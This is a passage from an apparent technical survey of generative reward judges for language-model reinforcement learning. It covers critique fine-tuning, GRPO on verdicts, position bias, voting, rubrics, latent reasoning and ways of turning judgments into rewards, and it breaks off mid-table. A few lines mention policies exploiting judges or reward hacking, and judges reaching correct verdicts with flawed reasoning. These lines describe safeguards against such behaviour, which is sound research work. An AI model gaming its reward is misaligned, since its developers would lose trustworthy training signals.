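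To train a reasoning judge, the builder adds a written critique to each example:

loss = −log P(critique | question, answers) − log P(correct letter | question, answers, critique)

A critique may have hundreds of tokens and the verdict has one, so most of this loss comes from the critique, and the source of the critiques matters a great deal. Mahan and colleagues first sampled critiques from the judge itself, kept those that ended in the correct verdict and trained on them, a method called STaR (for "self-taught reasoner"). In a second version, they gave the model the winning answer and prompted it to explain why that answer had won. A third version also used the critiques that ended in the wrong verdict, pairing them with correct ones and applying DPO to make the correct ones relatively more likely.

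The table compares these judges on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on RewardBench. Each score is a majority vote over 32 samples.

| Judge | Held-out pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, answer only | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the verdict alone | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct critiques | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Fine-tuned on explanations of the known winner | 73.2% | 69.5% |
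| DPO on its own correct and incorrect critiques | 73.6% | 82.6% |

Fine-tuning on correct critiques barely improved the judge, presumably because it could already write them. The incorrect critiques added the missing information about what to avoid. Training on explanations of a known winner worked well on familiar data, but the RewardBench score fell with each round, from 75.8% after the first to 69.5% after the third. Mahan and colleagues suspect that these explanations differ too much from what the judge would write unprompted. Finding reasons for a known verdict is also a different task from judging, which has to start from the answers.

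Critiques from a stronger model had a similar problem. After one round of training on GPT-4's critiques, the judge scored 62.9% on held-out pairs, lower than with no training. Two more rounds on its own critiques raised its score to 71.7%.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning removes the need for example critiques. The judge writes several evaluations of the same pair, a program checks each verdict against the preference label, and GRPO reinforces every token of the evaluations that reached the correct verdict. Three papers describing this approach appeared within about a month of each other in spring 2025: *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents DeepSeek-GRM; *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025); and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

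DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 give a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for anything else, while J1 gives 1 and 0. The choice of scale makes no difference under GRPO. If six of eight evaluations are correct, the advantages are +0.58 for the correct ones and −1.73 for the others on either scale.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts to J1. If their GRPO divides by the standard deviation in the usual way, this should change very little, yet accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on one benchmark and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on another. Both benchmarks are small (205 and 350 pairs), so gaps of this size between training recipes may well be chance.

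The methods differ more in the steps before reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues warm up the judge by fine-tuning it on its own samples, after discarding the incorrect ones and any pair that the judge always gets right. For hard pairs, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, but found that the resulting critiques sometimes skipped the reasoning. The warm-up is helpful but not essential, since the average over their benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 68.7% without it. Chen, Li and colleagues instead fine-tune three of their six judges on about 8,700 evaluations written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3. The other three start from existing reasoning models and skip this step. Chen, Li and colleagues report that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the judge's full reasoning ability, and that fine-tuning alone tends to overfit to patterns in the examples.

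J1 trains its judge directly with reinforcement learning and uses no human preferences. Its 22,000 pairs are synthetic. For mathematics problems, the worse answer is one that reaches the wrong result. For chat prompts, a model distorts the question and answers the distorted version, and that answer serves as the worse one. These labels are easy to produce and mostly reliable, but they train the judge much more to spot answers to the wrong question than to choose between two reasonable responses, such as two emails.

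### One answer or two

A pairwise judge can change its verdict when the two answers are swapped, which is known as position bias. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the untrained Llama 8B judge was right 67.4% of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3% in the other. Whitehouse and colleagues counter this by training on both orders of each pair in the same batch. In one version, the judge earns a reward only if it is correct in both orders.

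They also trained a pointwise judge, which gives a single answer a score from 0 to 10. The training answers had no score labels, so the judge scores the two answers of a pair separately and earns a reward if the preferred one scores higher. Because it sees one answer at a time, it can't have position bias, but it can give both answers the same score. The table shows results on pairs with checkable answers. The last column is the average accuracy over the two orders for pairwise judges, and the accuracy with each tie counted as half right for pointwise judges.

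| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips or ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted, pairwise | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| J1 70B, pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

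Whitehouse and colleagues conclude from the first column that pointwise judging is better, but the last column shows almost no difference. The pointwise judge is more consistent, but not much better at telling good answers from bad. Consistency is still worth having in a reward, because every verdict that flips with the order of the answers adds noise. However, a builder can get much the same benefit from a pairwise judge by running it in both orders and averaging the results, which takes twice the compute.

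DeepSeek-GRM combines features of pointwise and pairwise judges. Liu, Wang and colleagues call it pointwise because it gives each answer its own score from 1 to 10, but it reads all the answers together. It can therefore handle any number of answers in one pass and compare them directly. It can also have position bias, so they shuffle the answers before each sample.

### Voting over several samples

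A reasoning judge can write a different evaluation each time it runs, so several evaluations can be combined. Pairwise judges usually do this by majority vote. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores, which also makes the scale finer, since 32 scores from 1 to 10 can produce any total from 32 to 320.

Voting over several samples can add little accuracy. Mahan and colleagues' best judge was right on 72.1% of held-out pairs with one sample and 73.6% with a majority vote of 32. If its errors had been independent, the vote would have been right more than 99% of the time. Most errors must therefore recur across samples of the same pair, and voting can't correct those. Voting helped more on RewardBench, where it raised accuracy from 79.2% to 82.6%.

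Choosing which samples to count can improve results a little more. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model to predict whether an evaluation is correct, then added up the scores from only the 16 evaluations it rated highest out of 32. The average score rose from 67.9% with one sample to 71.0% with plain voting and 72.8% with this filter. With the filter, eight samples were enough to reach 72.0%, which is most of the gain.

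### Where the criteria come from

Mahan and colleagues' prompt lists the same six qualities for every question. The alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular question, often with weights. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), people can write the rubric, another model can generate it, or the judge can write its own before judging.

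RM-R1 instructs its judge to decide first whether the task is chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes weighted criteria, justifies them and compares the two answers against them. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself before looking at the two answers. DeepSeek-GRM writes "principles", which serve the same purpose as RM-R1's criteria. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed them, the model's average score fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

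Models don't automatically write useful principles, though. In an earlier test, GPT-4o scored 76.1% on difficult chat pairs without principles and 75.9% with its own. When Liu, Wang and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, the score rose to 77.8%. Good principles might achieve that score, but a builder couldn't expect it, because the filter used the test pairs' labels. The Gemma model that DeepSeek-GRM is built on benefited more, rising from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the filtered ones, but its own principles made no difference on a test of precise instructions.

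Generated criteria are often well formed but "weakly grounded" in the facts of the task, as *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. For example, "The email is clear and polite" could apply to any email, while "The email proposes a new deadline" is about the student's problem. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents, still describes rubric design as largely manual. *Rationale Matters* (2026) uses a proxy model to check the judge's rubrics during training, and its judge for images and text outperformed earlier ones with about a quarter of their data.

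### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Rewarding only the verdict works well in mathematics because it is hard to reach the right number by accident. But a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example in which a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picked the right answer for its structure and called both factually correct, although a human critic had found historical errors in the other one. By the paper's measure, the critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge.

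Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found a similar contrast between two OpenAI models with about equal accuracy. The models compared advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. o3 identified that one answer exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. The smaller o3-mini reached the same verdict, but cited as strengths the other answer's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters.

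Both papers compare the judge's critique with the reasons that human annotators wrote in HelpSteer3. This works better than asking a language model whether the critique is sound. On 49 hand-checked critiques, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% when it measured agreement with the human critic's main points. But agreement with people is an imperfect measure of sound reasoning. The best models in Wang, Liu and colleagues' test recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, and some of the other reasons they gave may have been good ones that the annotator didn't mention.

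The two papers use the comparison differently in training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a bonus to correct verdicts:

reward = 1 + λ × (1 if the critique matches, otherwise 0)

Wrong verdicts get 0, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply instead of adding, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons also earns nothing. Their version gives less reward to lucky guesses, but also to correct verdicts supported by good reasons that the annotator left out. With it, the judge recovered 37% of human reasons, up from 25%.

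Either method needs human critiques, which most preference datasets lack. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains a scalar model to predict the reward where no critique exists. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October, instead learn to predict what a good critique should mention. They start with 12,000 pairs that have human critiques and 48,000 that have only labels. A language model turns each human critique into a list of key points, and a rubric generator learns to write such lists for new pairs. A second component, the verifier, then marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's quality is

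q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a good critique of the two emails to the professor has four key points, and the judge covers two, omits one and gets one wrong. Then q is 4/7, or 0.57. If the judge had omitted both of the last two, q would be 0.67, so a false statement lowers q more than an omission does. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 + λq, a wrong one 0 and an unreadable one −1. Critiques that reach the same correct verdict but differ in q get different rewards, so GRPO can learn from groups in which every verdict is right.

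When every verdict in a group is wrong, EnGRICH shows the judge one of its failed critiques with the marked key points, but not the correct verdict, and asks it to try again. If the new verdict is correct, the new critique replaces the failed one in the group.

With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, EnGRICH averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. Among its correct verdicts, 17% came with flawed critiques, compared with 26% when Li and colleagues removed the critique reward. The earlier method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* averaged 67.2%, no better than rewarding verdicts alone. EnGRICH's average fell to about 66.7% when the rubric generator stopped learning after its initial training on human critiques. Supervising the critique therefore makes a judge more accurate only if the supervision remains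 good on pairs that no human has explained.

### Partial credit for each criterion

Asking the judge for more than one verdict also makes lucky guesses rarer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (May 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues have the judge give each criterion no, half or full credit. With five criteria there are 243 possible sets of marks, so a judge that guesses will rarely get them all right.

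They also train this judge with reinforcement learning. Several stronger models mark each answer on each criterion, the median mark becomes the label, and the judge's reward depends on how many of these labels it matches. Its reasoning is not supervised. The trained judge agreed with the labels on 95.0% of held-out criteria, though the labels came from other models, not people.

The "robust" part consists of limiting what the judge does and sees. Where a criterion has a definite answer, such as a date, the judge only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The judge never sees the correct value, because it might copy that instead of extracting the response's value. It also doesn't see the images used in the tasks, since it might work out the answer from them and credit the response with something it never stated.

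Yu and colleagues divide criteria into essential and additional ones. Failing one essential criterion, or only partly meeting two, reduces the reward to zero. If stating the new deadline is essential and brevity is additional, a short, graceful email that omits the deadline gets a reward of zero. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) marks each criterion from 0 to 4 and takes a simple weighted average, so good marks on other criteria could make up for the missing deadline. Both methods treat their ordinal marks as numbers, so half credit is worth exactly half as much as full credit.

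### Shortening the reasoning

Checking every criterion in writing takes hundreds of tokens, and voting multiplies that number. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentGRM, a judge that does most of this reasoning without writing it down. A language model normally chooses one token at each step and takes it as input for the next. LatentGRM instead takes as input a weighted blend of many tokens' internal representations, and each blend represents about eight tokens of written evaluation.

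Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder compresses 35,612 written evaluations into such blends, splitting the text at the ends of sentences and criteria where possible, and a decoder learns to recover the rest of each evaluation from the blends. In the second, the judge learns to produce the blends itself, followed by a verdict. Random noise in the blends makes each run slightly different, so voting across runs still works.

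Yuan and colleagues compared LatentGRM with a judge that writes out its evaluations, using the same data, rubrics and base model. With 8-billion-parameter models and five votes, LatentGRM's reasoning was about nine times shorter and it ran six to seven times faster. Its average accuracy was 69.0%, against 68.1% for the written judge. Nearly all of that lead comes from one of the eight benchmarks, and the averages on the other seven are practically equal, so the result is best read as the same accuracy with much less computation.

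However, nobody can read the judge's reasoning directly. A separate interpreter model turns the blends back into text, but Yuan and colleagues tested its accuracy on blends made from written evaluations, not on the judge's own. The interpreter also sees the question and both answers, so it could write a plausible evaluation without relying much on the blends. In a more convincing test, Yuan and colleagues changed one criterion in the rubric to favour a particular answer, then inserted the blends the judge produced into a prompt with the original rubric. The verdicts still shifted towards the favoured answer, so the blends do carry information about the criteria.

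### What developers report using

Technical reports from 2026 suggest that generative judges with written criteria have become common for open-ended tasks, usually alongside other rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document these practices only partly.

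In DeepSeek-V4, the policy judges its own answers. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, generative judges and outcome reward models, which score finished answers, so that each compensates for the others' weaknesses. Its developers consider generative judges harder to exploit but find that their scores vary more. They also include human-written answers in training to improve the model's style.

Developers disagree about whether to judge answers pointwise or pairwise. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a pairwise judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, so each answer needs only one comparison. It also lowers the reward for excessive length. For research reports, it instead uses a judge that marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent, scores each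 prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities. It adds a rule-based check to limit reward hacking, weighting the score and the check nine to one.

Some developers collect detailed judgments but leave the detail out of the reward. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a system for training agents, the judge works through general and task-specific criteria, but the policy receives only a 0 or a 1. *AgentOmnia* also lists the judge's computation as one of the main limits on training speed.

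## Turning a judge's output into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, but a generative judge writes text that usually ends in a whole-number score or the letter of the better answer. Developers can use the written score as the reward, calculate a reward from the probabilities of the judge's possible final tokens, or have the judge compare answers and count each answer's wins. GRPO compares each answer's reward only with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so a good conversion has to distinguish between those answers.

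### Whole-number scores and ties

Suppose a judge scores replies to the professor from 1 to 9. Just before writing the score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the nine digits. For one reply, it gives 10% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 40% to an 8. For another, it gives the same scores 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely score is 7 for both, so the written scores tie, even though the first reply has more probability on 8 and less on 6. The expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, reflects this difference. It is 7.3 for the first reply and 6.8 for the second.

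Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two ways of reading a verdict. Across four judges, two benchmarks and several prompt formats, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows RewardBench results for two answer-only judges that scored each response separately. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Pairs tied on the most likely score | Accuracy, most likely score | Accuracy, expected score | Expected score, tied pairs only |
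|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. For GPT-4o, getting 72% of the tied pairs right instead of 50% accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. For Llama, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

A finer scale does little to reduce ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi went from 9 levels to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate rose slightly, to 20%, and Llama's fell only to 24%. Judges may favour round numbers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 could choose any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values and gave tied scores to 66.5% of the pairs.

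Expected scores also have drawbacks. Computing them requires access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. The calculation also treats the scale as numerical. And because exact ties almost disappear, GRPO can magnify meaningless differences between equally good answers, as it does with scalar scores.

The same approach works for a judge that marks criteria as met or unmet. *SERPO* (2026) divides the probability of the positive verdict by the combined probability of both verdicts, so a borderline pass receives a lower reward than a confident one. However, it uses the probabilities from after the judge has reasoned, when they may be much less informative.

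### Why reasoning makes the verdict look certain

Once a judge has written that the first reply is better because it apologises and proposes a date, it is almost certain to continue with a verdict for the first reply. Most of its uncertainty was about which critique it would write. The overall probability of a verdict for A is a sum over all the critiques the judge might write:

P(A) = Σ P(critique) × P(A | critique)

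Suppose the judge writes a critique favouring A 70% of the time and then gives the matching verdict with probability 0.99. Averaged over critiques, P(A) is about 0.70, but a single run gives either 0.99 or 0.01. Used as a reward, either number looks like a confident judgment, although another run could easily reverse it.

Reasoning before the verdict can push a judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1. *RRC* reports that, in a judge trained on HelpSteer3 to score single answers after reasoning, 42.3% of the probabilities for the positive verdict were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9, leaving 11.7% in between. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning also narrows the score distributions of judges without special training. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution, on a 0-to-1 scale, averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

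In these experiments, reasoning usually didn't make the verdicts more accurate. When judges gave scores and the researchers took the average, judging without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning mostly helped when the judge had to pick the better of two answers. But these judges wrote only brief explanations and most had no training in judging, so the result may not apply to judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

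To keep the reasoning, a builder can run the judge several times and average the results. If six of eight runs favour A in the example above, the average is about 0.75, much closer to 0.70 than the result of any single run.

### Learning a distribution over ratings

A language model's ordinary training does not ensure that its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 describe an answer's quality well. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (ICLR 2026) trains these probabilities directly. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model takes scoring criteria, a prompt and one answer as input, followed by the word "Score:". The model writes no reasoning, and its probabilities for the nine digits are rescaled to add up to 1. The scale stops at 9 because most language models split 10 into two tokens.

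For each pair of chosen and rejected answers, training calculates the chance that a rating drawn from the chosen answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected answer's:

P(win) = Σ P(chosen rating = s) × P(rejected rating < s)

The sum runs over all ratings s, and the loss is −log P(win).

On a three-point scale, suppose the polite reply has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and the curt reply has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying them gives the probability of each combination:

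| | Curt reply 1 | Curt reply 2 | Curt reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Polite reply 1** | Tie, 0.05 | Loss, 0.03 | Loss, 0.02 |
| **Polite reply 2** | Win, 0.15 | Tie, 0.09 | Loss, 0.06 |
| **Polite reply 3** | Win, 0.30 | Win, 0.18 | Tie, 0.12 |

The polite reply wins with probability 0.63, ties with probability 0.26 and loses with probability 0.11, so the training loss is −log 0.63, or 0.46.

Ties earn no credit, so training pushes the two distributions apart. Moving 0.1 of the polite reply's probability from a rating of 2 to a rating of 3 turns some ties into wins and raises the chance of winning to 0.66. A single pair on its own would push the chosen answer towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, evidence pooled from similar answers keeps the ratings between these extremes.

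This training is ordinal, because the chance of winning would still be 0.63 if the three ratings were 1, 2 and 10. The reward is not ordinal, because the paper uses the expected score, and the spacing between scores comes from the digits rather than the preferences. The two replies score 2.5 and 1.7 on the original scale, a gap of 0.8, but 6.7 and 3.1 on the relabelled scale, a gap of 3.6.

A builder who objects to this could reward each answer by its average chance of beating the others in its GRPO group. This reward depends only on the order of the ratings and needs no extra model runs. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried a similar comparison on untrained judges, subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning (0.52 in the example). With GPT-4o, this method ranked 87.8% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 88.0% for the expected score. The choice makes little difference when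 ranking pairs, but it could matter more in GRPO.

The choice between the expected and the most likely rating matters much more. Switching to the most likely rating lowered the ordinal model's accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it caused so many ties.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a headline improvement of 2.9 to 7.4 points over earlier reward models. Its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, while the published models in the comparison ranged from 66.8% to 71.3%. Those baselines had different training data and often different base models. The new models all use Qwen2.5, while several baselines use the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In a fairer comparison, training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The new loss therefore probably adds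 one or two points, and the paper includes no test of whether it leads to a better policy.

### What good, normal and bad tags add

In the extended version of the model, the tag "bad" covers ratings of 1 to 3, "normal" 4 to 6 and "good" 7 to 9. The simplest formula for P(win) counts only combinations in which both ratings match their tags. If the chosen answer is good and the rejected one is bad, P(win) is the chance that the first is rated 7 to 9 multiplied by the chance that the second is rated 1 to 3. Training with this formula moves ratings into the right ranges, but shifting probability from a 7 to a 9 for the good answer doesn't change P(win).

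The final method, region flooding, expands the set of rating pairs that count into a triangle, so that raising the chosen rating or lowering the rejected one helps again. Without this step, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.9 points on a benchmark of answers with known correctness.

The tags barely changed average accuracy. The mean over the four benchmarks moved by −0.1, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.7 points for the models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. All four models did better on the known-correctness benchmark, by 1.1 to 2.1 points, and worse on RewardBench. The paper's explanation is that the tags were noisy. GPT-4o generated them, and people corrected them only where they could check the answer.

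Tags from human experts worked better, raising pairwise accuracy on conversations with fictional characters from 74.4% to 75.8%. But a Bradley-Terry model that used the same tags to weight its loss reached 75.3%, only half a point lower. The new model had a larger lead when choosing a good answer from five to ten candidates, at 55.8% against 53.4%.

The tags are more useful for giving the scores a fixed meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the Bradley-Terry model scores two correct answers to a grammar question 0.24 and −1.12, while the tagged model scores them 8.81 and 8.14. For a geometry problem, the tagged model gives a correct answer 8.06 and an incorrect one 3.13. A builder could discard every answer that scores below 7, although a fixed level makes no difference to GRPO.

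### Counting wins

A pairwise judge gives no scores, so its verdicts must be converted to rewards differently. *RRC* argues that judges are better at ranking than at scoring, so it builds the reward from comparisons. In the first version of its method, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins.

If four replies to the professor win three, two, one and no comparisons, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Any consistent ranking of four answers gives these same numbers, so four nearly identical emails would receive the same advantages as one excellent email, two mediocre ones and an insulting one. Win counts use ordinal information faithfully but don't measure the size of the gaps, although the paper says that these rewards reflect how much better one answer is than another.

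The second version compares each answer with a fixed set of anchors, answers written in advance by a reference policy. The reward is proportional to the number of anchors an answer beats. The gap between two rewards now partly reflects the difference in quality, because an excellent answer might beat seven of eight anchors and a mediocre one three. But ties become possible again. If the policy improves until most of its answers beat every anchor, those answers all get the same reward, and the builder will need stronger anchors.

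The judge can also vote several times on each comparison, and the vote margins can then be used to resolve cycles. Suppose reply A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each reply has one win, so GRPO would get no training signal from them. The repair procedure accepts the most lopsided results first. It puts A above B and B above C, then discards C's narrow win over A because it contradicts that order, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. The procedure is fast but does not always find the ranking that agrees with the most votes. Without the repair, the trained policy scored 0.6 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter one.

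### Do rankings train a better policy?

*RRC* used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B with several kinds of reward, sampling eight answers per prompt. For the probability-based reward, the judge compared each sampled answer with the policy's most likely answer, and the reward was the probability that the judge would choose the sampled answer. The table shows results for policies that reason before answering, trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

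| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 6.4% | – |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 8.2 hours |
| Verdict probability, reasoning judge | 35.8% | 7.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Verdict probability, answer-only judge | 35.1% | 8.0% | – |
| Wins against the other answers | 38.7% | 9.0% | 13.2 hours |
| The same, with eight votes and cycle repair | 40.0% | 10.4% | 15.2 hours |
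| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 10.6 hours |
| The same, with eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% | 11.8 hours |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. The small differences between the ranking methods could therefore be due to chance. Their advantage over the probability-based reward is more convincing because it also appeared with smaller judges, with policies that answer without reasoning, and with Qwen2.5 as the policy.

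The comparison with the scalar model is less fair. The judges were trained on HelpSteer3's human-written explanations as well as its preferences, while the scalar model was trained only on which answer won. The gap between 33.2% and 41.3% therefore combines the effects of extra training data, a generative judge and a different reward calculation. The increase from 35.8% to 41.3% is a better test of the reward calculation because both results use the same judge.

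Even that step also changes the number of opponents, since the probability-based reward compares each answer with one opponent and the anchor method uses eight. *RRC* tried to rule out extra computation as the cause of the difference by giving the probability method the same number of judge runs. With 3-billion-parameter judges, the probability method reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with about 36% for the ranking methods. But repeated votes against one opponent can only show more precisely whether an answer beats that opponent, so they cannot separate two answers that both beat it easily.

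The missing experiment is to average the verdict probabilities over all eight anchors. Counting the anchors that an answer beats is the same calculation with each probability rounded to 0 or 1. If the unrounded version worked equally well, the gain would come from having more opponents rather than from ranking. The result for the answer-only judge suggests that crowded probabilities are not the whole problem. Dropping the reasoning should have spread them out, yet the policy's score hardly changed. However, the judge may also have become less accurate, which could have offset the benefit.

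Eight anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when a group has more than 17 answers, so *RRC*'s claim that anchors reduce it also needs correcting. Comparing eight answers with one another takes 28 comparisons, and comparing each with eight anchors takes 64. With eight votes per comparison, the totals are 224 and 512 votes. The anchor runs were still faster. The paper attributes this to writing the anchors in advance, but that cannot explain an advantage over a method that needs no anchors. The anchor runs may have been faster because the judge can compare each answer with the anchors as soon as the policy has written it, without waiting for the rest of the group.

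### A second test, with tournaments

An independent experiment supports using comparisons, though less clearly. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports. They kept the judge, data, number of answers and training steps the same and changed only how they turned the judge's feedback into a reward. After the first pass through the data, the model scored 46.3 when the reward was an answer's win rate against the other seven answers, 42.8 when the judge scored each criterion separately, and 38.6 when the judge gave a single overall score.

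After the second pass, the policy trained on a single overall score had fallen to 32.1, the same as before training. The policy trained on win rates had reached 50.6, and one trained on criterion scores with GDPO, a variant of GRPO for rewards with several parts, had reached 50.7. With a suitable training algorithm, absolute scores can therefore work as well as comparisons.

*ArenaRL* (2026) calls comparing every pair of answers in a large group intractable in online training, and uses the full set of comparisons mainly as a standard for judging tournaments that need fewer. Yang and colleagues also tried knockout tournaments, in which the winner of each match gets a point and moves to the next round. Eight answers need only seven matches, but four of them lose in the first round and tie on zero points, so the researchers reshuffle the answers, repeat the tournament and add up the points.

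Four knockouts take 28 matches, the same number as comparing every pair. This design scored 46.3 after the first pass, level with the full comparison, and 55.0 after the second, 4.5 points ahead. The results varied erratically with the settings. Three knockouts scored 52.3 after the first pass but 47.8 after the second. The paper's headline gain of 4.52 points comes from the best of ten tournament designs, and the same model served as judge in training and in the final evaluation. The results are stronger evidence that comparisons can work than that any particular tournament is best.

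### When scores and comparisons disagree

A judge's scores often conflict with its comparisons, which makes the choice between the two formats matter more. A judge can give one reply a 4 and another a 3, then prefer the second when it sees them together. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) found such conflicts in 23.3% of pairs when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers from 1 to 5, and in 28.0% for GPT-4o.

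These figures include pairs with equal scores where the comparison picked a winner, which reflects the coarse scale more than a contradiction. Using expected scores on a 100-point scale reduced the Llama figure to 14.9%, at least partly because such scores rarely tie.

Copying the formula for those expected scores as printed would compress the scale. The formula applies an exponential function to the probabilities and rescales the results, which flattens the distribution. On a five-point scale, an answer that the judge was certain deserved a 5 would score about 3.5. This mostly preserves the order of the answers, but an ordinary average does not need this step.

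Comparisons can also conflict with one another. The Llama judge's comparisons contained a cycle or a contradiction involving ties in 15.2% of sets of five answers. Wang, Song and colleagues reduced this share to 4.4% by running each comparison in both orders, adding the probabilities and choosing the most likely outcome. The standard method declares a tie whenever the two orders disagree, which creates many additional ties.

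Most of the contradictions involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. A judge with sensible scores can still fail the test in this way if it detects only differences above some threshold, because two differences that are each too small to detect can add up to a detectable one.

Accuracy also improved, but less than consistency did. The 70-billion-parameter judge's exact agreement with the reference verdicts rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%, although an 8-billion-parameter judge improved by six points. When Wang, Song and colleagues used the new scores to choose DPO training pairs, the policies' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 19.1% to 20.5% for Llama and from 16.8% to 18.5% for Qwen. Both increases are small enough that they could be due to chance.

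Developers can also train a judge to be consistent between scoring answers individually and comparing them in pairs. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards a judge when its pairwise verdict agrees with the reference scores for the two answers. The reference scores matter because a judge that always favoured the longer answer would also be consistent across both formats.

### Choosing the best of several answers

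Builders often check a judge by measuring how well its scores correlate with reference scores across a whole dataset. This can be very misleading when the judge is used to choose between answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to one prompt have reference scores of 9 and 8, and two answers to a harder medicine question have reference scores of 3 and 2. A judge gives them 8, 9, 2 and 3. The correlation is 0.95 because the judge gives higher scores to answers to the easier prompt, but it picks the worse answer to both prompts.

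Landesberg measured this effect with 5,000 real chatbot prompts and four answers to each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. To measure the practical effect, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the judge achieved:

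recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

The judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, when guessing would find it 25% of the time. The same pattern appeared for five other judges on a sample of about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, whole dataset | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
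|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
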